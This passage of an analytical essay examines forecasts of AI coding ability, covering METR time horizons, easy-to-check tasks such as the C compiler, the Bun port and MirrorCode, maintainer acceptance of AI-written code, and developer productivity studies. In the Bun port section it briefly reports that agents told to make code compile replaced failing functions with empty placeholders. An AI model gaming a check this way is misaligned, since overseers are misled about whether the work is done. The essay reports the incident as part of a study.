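The AI Futures Project largely accepted this. It said the forecasters had tried to balance constant and accelerating growth in a single estimate because treating them separately would have been more complicated, and it agreed that this "was not implemented in an ideal way". It added that keeping the doubling time the same wouldn't have made a large difference, since the time horizon played a fairly small part in the benchmarks and gaps model.

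That last claim is doubtful. Keeping the doubling time at 4.7 months would add about nine months at the 2024 pace. The climb to month-long projects was also the largest step after RE-Bench saturation, at about two fifths of the sum of Lifland's medians for all the steps. The effect in calendar time would be smaller because the model assumes AI speeds up research along the way, but the project gave no figure for that smaller effect.

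Overshoot is a better defense of the cut than the one the project gave. A correction for overshoot addresses the difference between METR's tasks and the milestone, so it is valid whether or not growth accelerates. Titotal's objection applies only to the part of the cut that accounts for acceleration. To keep only the overshoot correction in the constant case, Lifland and Jurkovic would have needed separate estimates of the two parts. They hadn't made them, so there was no way to tell how much of the cut to keep.

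Titotal also found an inconsistency with a later step, in which AI systems go from small codebases to large ones. Lifland's estimate for that step assumed a doubling time of three months, but the model's median doubling time is already three months at RE-Bench saturation, about five doublings earlier. In the accelerating case, the doubling time would fall to about 1.8 months over those five doublings. Lifland counted two doublings, for a total of six months, and halved the result to three. With the shorter doubling time, he would have arrived at 1.8 months. This mistake makes the forecast a little over a month too late, so it partly offsets the unjustified speed-up in the constant case, though not in the same simulations. The AI Futures Project conceded that the objection "might be true".

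Neither titotal's critique nor the replies to it discuss the overshoot argument. They leave open whether METR's month-long tasks would offer less feedback than the milestone does, and by how much.

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) still extends METR's trend, but now to a guess at the horizon needed for an "Automated Coder", a system that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It has no RE-Bench stage, so it no longer needs a separate doubling time for reaching month-long projects. A forecaster who expects the suite to overshoot can lower the required horizon, just as Lifland raised it to account for shortfall. With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in 2032, while the old ones put it in 2027 to 2028, but the project attributes most of that delay to changes in how it models AI's contribution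 to AI research.

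## Why easy-to-check tasks were reached early

Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the long tasks in METR's suite would give the worker less feedback than their one-month milestone does. Nobody could test this guess in April 2025, when AI systems were still far from finishing month-long projects. A year later, AI systems were producing software that would have taken engineers months or years. In the best-documented cases, the system had an easy, automatic way to check its work.

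An *easy-to-check task* is one whose result the AI system can test repeatedly and with little effort while it works. Copying an existing program is an example, because the system can run the original and the copy on the same input and compare the outputs.

### Feedback in training and feedback at work

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argued in April 2026 that easy checking helps at two levels. At one level, it helps the developer train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to high scores. Every attempt needs a score, and a program that runs tests can supply one without a person looking at the work. The developer can also use such scores to compare training methods.

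The check also helps when the trained system works on a real project, because the system can run tests on unfinished work, see what fails, and try something else. Greenblatt says he had not properly allowed for both effects in his earlier forecasts.

Some tasks can be checked by the developer but not by the AI system doing them. In a coding exercise with hidden tests, for instance, the developer can score the finished program, but the system gets no feedback from the tests while it works. Greenblatt's impression is that AI systems do much worse on such tasks than on ones they can check themselves. The further drop on tasks that even the developer can't readily score seems to him much smaller. He hasn't measured either drop, but if he is right, being able to check during the work matters more than the extra training that a developer's score makes possible.

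Some of METR's tasks don't let the worker check an answer partway through, so METR's trend would lag behind what the same systems can do on tasks where they can test their work as they go.

### Why mistakes stop being fatal

The work starts with the tests, which the AI system can write if the project has none. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises developers who are moving a program to a new language to first check that the original program passes the tests and a deliberately broken version fails them.

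The system then runs the tests and gets a list of failures. It picks one, looks for the cause, changes the code, and reruns all the tests to see whether the change broke anything else. Then it moves on to the next failure. Because it can choose its next step from the list, it can keep making progress without a good overall plan.

AI systems repeat this loop much faster than people do. On RE-Bench, the agents checked their score about every two minutes, compared with about every 18 minutes for the human experts.

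A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a project consists of many small steps and the AI system gets each one wrong with a probability of 1%. If a single mistake ruins the project, the chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at 69 steps. Now suppose that tests expose 95% of the mistakes and the system repairs every mistake they expose. Only one step in 2,000 leaves a lasting error, so the chance of success falls to one half at about 1,390 steps, 20 times as many. In general, the number of steps at which success falls to one half is roughly

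0.69 / (e × (1 − c))

where e is the chance of a mistake at each step and c is the share of mistakes that the system finds and repairs.

This formula also shows how the horizon could grow faster than exponentially. Raising c from 90% to 92% makes the horizon 1.25 times as long, while raising it from 96% to 98% doubles it. At 100%, the horizon has no limit. Greenblatt similarly argues that a system that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can continue indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. He expects this point to come sooner on easy-to-check tasks, where mistakes are easier to find.

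He thinks AI systems are already well past it on these tasks, but nobody has published a series of horizons that would confirm this. The formula also allows ordinary exponential growth. If each new model halves the share of mistakes that get through, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the horizon doubles each time. There is also a ceiling, because rerunning can't expose a mistake that the tests don't cover.

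### Twenty times longer, where Greenblatt had expected four

Greenblatt made his estimate for software tasks that are easy to check and need few ideas that aren't already on the internet. He put the 50% time horizon on these tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and thought well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four.

A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, and a factor of four is two doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, METR's trend would predict such tasks about 17 months too late, compared with the eight months Greenblatt had expected.

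He also put the horizon somewhere between a month and several years for publicly available models on March 1, 2026, with a budget similar to what a person would cost. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six weeks of work, which is near the bottom of his range. A three-year horizon would be 500 times METR's figure.

Greenblatt based both estimates on a compiler written by Anthropic's models, some results in computer security, unpublished work by METR and the research institute Epoch AI, and his own projects, rather than on a set of tasks that people had timed.

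In two of those projects, Greenblatt had AI systems build software that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. He estimated that the systems did 3 to 12 months of useful work, but he doesn't name the software, so nobody else can check the results. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but was worse in others, with bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. By his figures, the systems did at most about a third of the work. The projects are therefore evidence that AI can make months of progress, but they aren't examples of AI finishing tasks that take people years.

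Greenblatt spent one to two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, how to measure it, and what infrastructure to use, though he could reuse much of it elsewhere. He also had to remind the systems of their priorities, push them to continue when they treated the work as finished, and tell them to clean up their code. Many of their mistakes would have been obvious to someone who barely knew the project, so he expected that 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot. The code was low quality, but he has since found methods that he thinks would have made it mostly acceptable.

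Easy checking was not enough in another project, where the systems tried to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimized heavily. They could measure every attempt, but they made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They mostly made small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. This is why Greenblatt limits his estimate to tasks that need few new ideas.

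Some of the 20-fold difference might come from the software around the models, which in Greenblatt's case divided the work among many agents. He thinks better software would moderately raise results on METR's suite. But he attributes most of the difference to the tasks, because solutions to METR's are harder to check and to improve in small steps.

### A compiler, a port and 25 copied programs

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C programming language in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

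Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones, so he set up stricter automatic tests to block such changes. Repairs and new features still kept breaking things, and he tried hard but failed to fix several of the compiler's faults. Even with all its optimizations turned off, GCC, a standard open-source compiler, produces more efficient programs. Carlini calls the code reasonable but nowhere near expert quality. Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, reviewed it and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*.

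The second case is a port, the translation of a program into another programming language. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript code, moved it from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000. He supervised about 64 copies of Claude working at once, many of them a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is not a neutral judge, but Anthropic has used the port in its Claude Code product since June.

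Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks and worked equally well on the old and new versions. The agents first translated the files, then worked through about 16,000 compilation errors, and then turned to the failing tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code when every test passed on all six platforms.

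He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. At one point he told them to get the code to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He stopped this by giving stricter instructions to the agents that reviewed the code. The tests also missed 19 faults that the port introduced, which the team has since fixed. Gergely cautions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the method needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

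The test suite doesn't have to exist beforehand. Anthropic describes another port that produced 165,000 lines over a weekend, although the original program had no suitable test suite. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. It then designed more tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing what failed.

These are single projects, chosen and reported by people who work at Anthropic. *MirrorCode*, which Greenblatt described as forthcoming from METR and Epoch AI, is a benchmark, so its results also include failures. Rein (2026) announced the first results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. In the finished version, released in June, AI systems have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code.

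The system can run the original program on any input, read its documentation, and test its own code at any time. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that a system can't pass by storing the right answers. An attempt succeeds only if the output matches exactly on every test.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's rule.

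Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, adds that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and another four had at least one that scored over 99%. The systems had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

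All these programs are open source, so the models' training data probably included the originals. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization may have raised the scores, but it probably doesn't explain most of the successes.

### Easy to check or easy to split?

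Replies to Greenblatt's post suggested instead that these tasks were reached early because they are easy to divide among many workers who each know little about the whole. For example, a large team could rebuild a program that would take one engineer a year, even if every member left after a few days. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, see how the original program behaves, write the missing piece, and confirm that nothing else had broken.

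On this view, AI systems have a horizon of perhaps a few days or a week, and the tasks only look longer because we measure them by the time one person would need. Such a team would also write code that is hard to maintain and make many mistakes in the parts the tests don't cover, and AI systems have the same weaknesses in these projects.

Greenblatt accepted that the horizon could well be a few days if measured this way. But he said a system with a one-week horizon by this measure might speed up AI research a great deal, because it could do much longer projects in pieces. He added that his estimate assumes AI budgets of 1% to 100% of what people would cost, rather than unlimited labor.

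The compiler project offers a rough test. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each of Carlini's agents could work on a different one. But they had to compile the Linux kernel as a whole, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work. They could still check whether the kernel worked, but they could no longer divide the work. They made progress again after Carlini compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler, which let different agents look for bugs in different files.

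This supports the rival explanation but doesn't settle the matter. A single agent might have continued slowly through the kernel's bugs, and the simple set-up that Epoch AI used for MirrorCode had no team of agents. The effects of easy checking and of splitting up the work are also hard to separate in practice. The GCC trick gave the agents both smaller pieces of work and a more precise check, because it narrowed down which files contained the bug.

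The explanations lead to different forecasts for long projects that have good tests but are hard to divide. If easy checking matters more, AI systems should do well on these projects too. If easy division matters more, success at copying programs is weak evidence of how they will do on these projects, and METR's trend overshoots the one-month milestone only for projects that agents can do in pieces.

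### The one-month milestone, condition by condition

If the overshoot guess is right, AI systems will handle month-long projects that come with tests while their horizon on METR's suite is still well below a month. The table compares the cases with the conditions that Lifland and Jurkovic set for that milestone.

| Condition | What the milestone requires | What the 2026 cases show |
|---|---|---|
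| Length | About a month of human work | Met on estimated times: 2 to 17 weeks for gotree, about three person-years for Bun |
| Code size | Up to 10,000 changed lines, in files totaling up to 20,000 | Met: gotree is close to this limit, and the compiler and Bun are far above it |
| Tests provided | Clear instructions, unit tests and other feedback | Met, but with an existing program to compare against as well |
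| Cost and speed | The same as a person's | Met for gotree and probably for Bun |
| Variety | A wide variety of AI research software projects | Not shown |
| Reliability | 80% success | Not shown |

Gotree cost $251 and replaced at least 80 hours of human work, which is about $3 an hour. Gergely compares the $165,000 cost of Bun's port to one engineer's yearly base salary at a mid-tier company. The port therefore cost about a third as much as three such engineers' yearly salaries, not counting Sumner's own time.

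Feedback is easier to get in these cases than in the milestone. A port or a copy can be checked against the original on any input, and GCC served the same purpose for part of the compiler work. The milestone includes instructions and tests, but a new research tool has no finished version to compare it with. Some of the success in these cases may therefore not carry over to the milestone.

Variety is also doubtful. MirrorCode's programs range from cryptography to data compression, but the task is always to copy a program, and none of the other cases is an AI research project. Greenblatt thinks only a limited part of current AI research consists of easy-to-check tasks that need few new ideas. Such tasks include building well-specified internal tools and writing a fast version of a precisely described experiment. Speeding up a full-scale training run often doesn't qualify, because checking the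 result takes expensive experiments.

The 56% solve rate is below the required 80% reliability. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because MirrorCode's programs differ in length and a single wrong output out of thousands counts as failure. We can't estimate a success rate from Sumner's and Carlini's projects, because each is a single result and people are more likely to write about projects that went well.

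The cases support the direction of the 2025 guess. When Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, METR's measurements for leading models were around 12 to 16 hours, and even the lowest estimate for gotree is 80 hours. The size of the overshoot is much less certain. Overshoot could account for a little under two doublings in the 2025 forecast, while Greenblatt's factor of 20 is a little over four. However, his factor applies at 50% success, and the milestone requires 80%.

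The horizons at those success rates could be far apart. Greenblatt expects the 50% horizon on easy-to-check tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, while the 90% horizon will be more like hours or days. On a modest reading of this forecast, the 50% horizon would be a year of work (2,000 hours) and the 90% horizon 20 hours, a ratio of 100. On a logistic curve like METR's, the 80% horizon would then be about 18 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with only about five times shorter on METR's own suite.

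If the curve was already that shallow when Greenblatt made his estimate, his factor of 20 at 50% success shrinks to 20 × 5/18, or about 5.5, at 80%. That is 2.5 doublings instead of 4.3, or 10 months instead of 17. If the 50% horizon is 1,000 times the 90% one, which his forecast also allows, the factor at 80% is only about 1.3, and the overshoot is less than two months.

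## Work that tests do not fully check

Sumner needed little more from the Rust version of Bun than for it to pass the tests, but the tests still missed 19 faults. Ordinary work at an AI company is harder to check. A change to shared code has to fit the way colleagues write code, include tests and documentation, and solve the problem somebody had in mind, which they perhaps described badly. A program can check only part of this. If AI systems do worse on the rest, METR's trend overstates how close they are to being superhuman coders.

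### Messy tasks in METR's suite

Some of the evidence comes from METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues had two contractors and a researcher mark which of the 16 messy features each longer task had, then counted the features to get a messiness score. Compared with what a task's length predicted, models did about eight percentage points worse for each additional feature. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not, so most of the difference in performance between tasks of equal length comes from other factors.

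The scores also cover a narrow range. They averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending their straight line from an average task to a research paper would lower the predicted success rate by 47 to 96 percentage points. Success rates can't fall below zero, so the line can't stay straight that far, and nobody has measured where it bends.

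Judging by transcripts of their attempts, the models struggled partly because they lacked feedback. Without unit tests or a script to check answers, they often couldn't tell whether their solution was right. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length ask the worker to guess a hidden function when every probe of it counts against the worker.

A forecaster also needs to know whether AI systems improve more slowly on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a cleaner and a messier group. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025, and the messier group showed no plateau. That suggests AI systems lag on messy tasks by a roughly constant amount, which a forecaster could correct for by adding a fixed number of doublings. But even the messier group was fairly clean compared with a research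 project.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

METR scores all of its tasks automatically, so comparing them with each other can't show how much the scoring misses. In August 2025, METR studied this using 18 real requests for changes to open-source software. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. The changes had taken the projects' maintainers 20 minutes to four hours, and 1.3 hours on average.

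An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each change. METR scored the results with tests the agent never saw, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project's main code without further changes.

Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests hadn't caught. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, about a third of the time the original changes took. Such a submission fails a milestone that requires AI to finish the job alone, though someone forecasting how much AI speeds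 up programmers would count it as a good part of the work done.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests about as often as its results on METR's suite would predict. Its horizon there was about an hour, so a success curve of the usual steepness would predict about 44% success at 1.3 hours, and it achieved 38%. The core logic of these changes was therefore no harder than METR's tasks. The models struggled with the requirements that the tests left out.

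METR gives several reasons not to generalize too far from this result. Both projects are mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict standards that much other software doesn't have. METR chose changes that came with many good tests, which may make them better specified than usual. The agent program was basic, and the people who judged the submissions and estimated the repair times weren't the original authors.

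METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study, in which four actual maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or send back.) The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written.

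The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of them. This shows how much such decisions vary between reviewers and over time. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the acceptance score was 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

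METR made some allowances for the AI systems by removing their leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But each system had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after reading the reviewer's comments. So METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines. METR puts the average in its August 2025 study at more than 500 lines. Reviewers might reject larger changes more often because there is more to object to, but the two studies used different models and reviewers, so comparing them can't show whether they do.

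Tests can also be too strict, making a model's score too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue, so in this sample the error is small compared with a difference of 24 points.

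### A constant lag can look like a growing one

In the same study, acceptance scores rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. For models that led the field at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance scores rose faster than test scores. METR calls the result weak evidence.

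A firmer result still wouldn't show that AI systems are falling further behind on the unchecked requirements. Success rates usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Suppose that the odds of passing the tests triple every year, and that acceptance by maintainers follows exactly one year behind:

| Year | Passes the tests | Maintainers accept | Difference |
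|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 15 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| 4 | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The difference between test scores and acceptance widens and then narrows, although the lag is one year throughout. Similarly, the equal gains on METR's clean and messy tasks may not represent equal progress, because 40 points near the middle of the curve can represent less progress than 40 points near the top. To find out whether a lag is growing, we need to know how many months acceptance takes to reach the level that test scores reached earlier.

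The reasons for rejection suggest that acceptance by maintainers does rise, but later than test performance. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge hardly rose, but the reason for many rejections shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so better test performance doesn't automatically lead to better code quality.

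### What programmers gain from AI

Tests and maintainers' verdicts don't measure the time a person spends explaining the job to an AI system, waiting for it and correcting the result. METR's experiments with programmers measure the total time a task takes, including these steps. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI than on tasks where they couldn't, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Many of the tasks took about an hour, which was also Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. METR suspected that requirements its benchmarks don't score partly explained the slowdown.

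METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results the following February. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. With AI, ten developers from the first experiment took 18% less time, and 47 new ones took 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

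METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than it measured. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording how long a task took.

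*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much these omissions might matter. Using assumptions that deliberately favour large benefits, it puts the speedup at about 20%, which its author doesn't offer as a best guess. The true figure could be even higher, because no reanalysis can recover tasks that nobody submitted.

People report much larger gains when asked. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median speedup of three times, which would mean 67% less time per task. But when respondents estimated how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

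METR had expected value to lag behind speed, because people use AI for things that have become quick to do but don't matter much. For example, a researcher may have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand but adds little to the project. A test can show that the dashboard works, but not whether it was worth building.

Even the lower figures may be too high. In METR's first experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. Two of them had public work METR could examine, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains.

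These results are hard to convert into a shortfall measured in doublings, because time saved depends on more than whether the system completes the task. A user who checks every line may save little time even when the system does the task perfectly, and a failed attempt can still save hours. The direction of change is more informative. Ten of the same developers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup in less than a year, so whatever made AI unhelpful in early 2025 was not permanent.

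### Work inside AI companies

Outsiders rarely see how AI systems perform on an AI company's own work. In the Redwood Research post that put horizons on easy-to-check tasks at around 20 times METR's figures, Greenblatt also estimates that horizons on tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. That is a shortfall of 1 to 1.6 doublings, or four to six months if the horizon doubles every four months. He adds that the gap doesn't seem to be growing rapidly.

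This is smaller than the shortfall in Lifland's 2025 forecast, where difficulties missing from METR's tasks accounted for perhaps a factor of four. But Lifland was considering much longer projects, and a random sample of internal tasks includes many routine ones. A superhuman coder must also handle unusual tasks, where the gap may be wider.

Greenblatt doesn't say how he arrived at the factor or whose working time he means. Kwa and colleagues tested models on five issues from METR's own code, and maintainers graded the results by hand. The models did worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but their results matched the contractors' times. One issue, which asked for simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor over an hour and a half. The models failed at it in about 30 attempts. If Greenblatt measures internal tasks by how long the company's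 own engineers take, their knowledge of the code could explain a factor of two or three, even if poor feedback contributed nothing.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Unless some of those interventions were unnecessary, the agents would have succeeded less than half as often on those tasks without help.

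The results also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These are probably the hardest to check, so the published success rates may be too high for the work as a whole. But the figures may understate how much the agents improved, because researchers handed over more complex tasks as the year went on, and a four-hour task in July may have been harder than one in January.

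OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This goal does not cover defining the tasks, which is also part of research. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

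### Whether the lag should last

One possible cause of the lag is that people instruct the agents poorly. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems its maintainers complained about, such as ignoring a project's conventions. If so, better instructions should close the lag even without better models. For the August 2025 study, METR had already spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, including those about testing, but none of the four passing submissions had adequate tests. The study used an early-2025 model, and later models may follow instructions better.

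Greenblatt had both kinds of problem when he tried to automate AI safety research. At first, Claude Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the work, which he mostly fixed with better prompts and a better program around the model. His biggest obstacle was then the systems' poor judgment. They made somewhat bad choices, or rated results as good when they weren't. He partly made up for this by having them do the work much more thoroughly than a person would. This let them complete fairly straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. His experience suggests that poor instructions explain part of the lag, and that this part is the easiest to remove.

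Training may explain more of the lag. If developers continue to concentrate on work that a program can grade, AI systems will improve faster at that work and the lag will grow. METR suggests that the lag could instead shrink if AI systems can judge the remaining qualities, such as clear documentation, well enough to supply the training scores themselves. Code quality improved from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, which shows that AI systems can improve on qualities that tests don't check.

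*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* is more pessimistic about training, arguing that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most kinds of work, and that neither simulations nor more efficient learning can replace that data. On this view, the lag would persist even after AI had automated AI research. The argument is strongest for jobs that leave few records and weaker for code review, because large open-source projects discuss their changes in public and AI companies have their own engineers' work to learn from.

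The worst case for a forecaster is that judgment improves more slowly than other skills, and Greenblatt believes it does. He thinks this is because judgment comes mostly from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. He estimates that progress from pretraining is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. If the horizon on METR's suite doubles every four months, the horizon on tasks that depend on judgment would then double every eight to twelve months. A gap of 2.5 times would grow to between seven and ten times within a year.

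Such rapid growth is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's own observation that the gap on internal tasks isn't growing rapidly. Perhaps most of those tasks need only a little judgment, so slow improvement in judgment hasn't yet limited progress on them. It would later, once AI systems could handle everything else. Greenblatt also expects unusually fast progress in pretraining during 2026, which might remove this limit before then.

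The lag could also shrink if the requirements for merging code changed. AI systems can read code quickly and remember a lot of it, so a codebase they maintain might need less documentation or tidy formatting. METR considers this somewhat unlikely, because documentation and formatting become more useful as a project grows. Still, a forecaster who includes today's merging standards in the milestone is assuming that they will stay the same.

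These possibilities lead to very different dates. Suppose the best system has a 40-hour horizon on METR's suite and a 16-hour horizon on company tasks, and a milestone requires 160 hours on company tasks. METR's trend alone, at four months per doubling, would put the milestone eight months away. If the lag stays constant, reaching 160 hours on company tasks takes 3.3 doublings at the same pace, or 13 months. If the horizon on company tasks doubles only every eight to twelve months, the milestone is 27 to 40 months away.

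A forecaster can correct for a constant lag by adding five months, but a growing lag requires a separate trend for company tasks. OpenAI's series provides some data for that trend, but it covers only seven months and includes many successes that needed a person's help.

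## What a single fitted trend can and cannot show

A separate trend for company tasks would show whether AI systems are falling further behind on them, but not what makes those tasks hard for the systems. METR's own trend has the same limitation. Longer tasks in METR's suite also tend to involve more code and less feedback, so length, code or feedback could explain why success rates fall as tasks get longer. This *confounding* matters for forecasting because a milestone rarely combines these difficulties in the same proportions as the suite.

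### Two explanations for the same results

Suppose that only length and missing feedback make tasks harder. A simple model uses the log-odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the chance of success p is one half:

log-odds = a − b × log₂ L − c × F

Here a is the system's ability, L is the task's length, F is the amount of feedback missing, and b and c measure how much length and missing feedback lower the log-odds of success. If F rises by a fixed amount k with each doubling of length, the log-odds fall by b + ck per doubling. We can estimate that total from the suite's results, but not how much of it comes from length.

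METR estimates that the log-odds of success on its original suite fall by roughly 0.6 each time task length doubles. Suppose the best system has an 8-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks, and the milestone is 50% success on 128-hour tasks with as much feedback as the suite's 8-hour ones. If length accounts for the whole 0.6, the system would succeed on 8% of the milestone's tasks, and its horizon would have to double four times to reach the milestone, which takes 16 months at four months per doubling. If length accounts for only 0.2 and reduced feedback on longer tasks for the other 0.4, the system already succeeds on 31% of them and would reach the milestone in a little over five months. Both explanations fit the suite's results equally well.

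Some short real tasks are messy and some long ones are clean, so Kwa and colleagues could estimate the effect of messiness at a given length. But they only compared tasks that already differed in messiness, and the messier tasks may also be harder in ways that nobody recorded.

The mix of tasks can also change abruptly from one length to the next. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of METR's one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour ones. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, its success rate should have fallen only to about 45%. The drop to zero could be partly luck, because there are so few tasks in that range, but it is far too steep for length alone to explain.

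METR (2026) regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. When METR left out the few tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At four months per doubling, that drop is equivalent to about three months of progress. For most other models, the horizon changed by only 5% to 10%.

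Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, whose problems are all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimization problems, and RE-Bench also lets the worker check the score at any time. So the eight-hour tasks that raised this model's horizon gave unusually good feedback.

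Longer tasks added later may not have the same mixture. The tasks METR added in November 2026 are reportedly more open-ended, and models do worse on them. If horizons on the enlarged suite grow more slowly than before, AI progress may have slowed, or the added tasks may be harder for their length.

### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's logistic curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they reanalyzed METR's results. They started from a version of METR's method in which all AI systems share one slope. In their Model 1, they replaced its straight line with a flexible curve f that can only rise:

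log-odds = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the system's ability, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is the same for every system. The curve f, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, converts human time into difficulty for AI.

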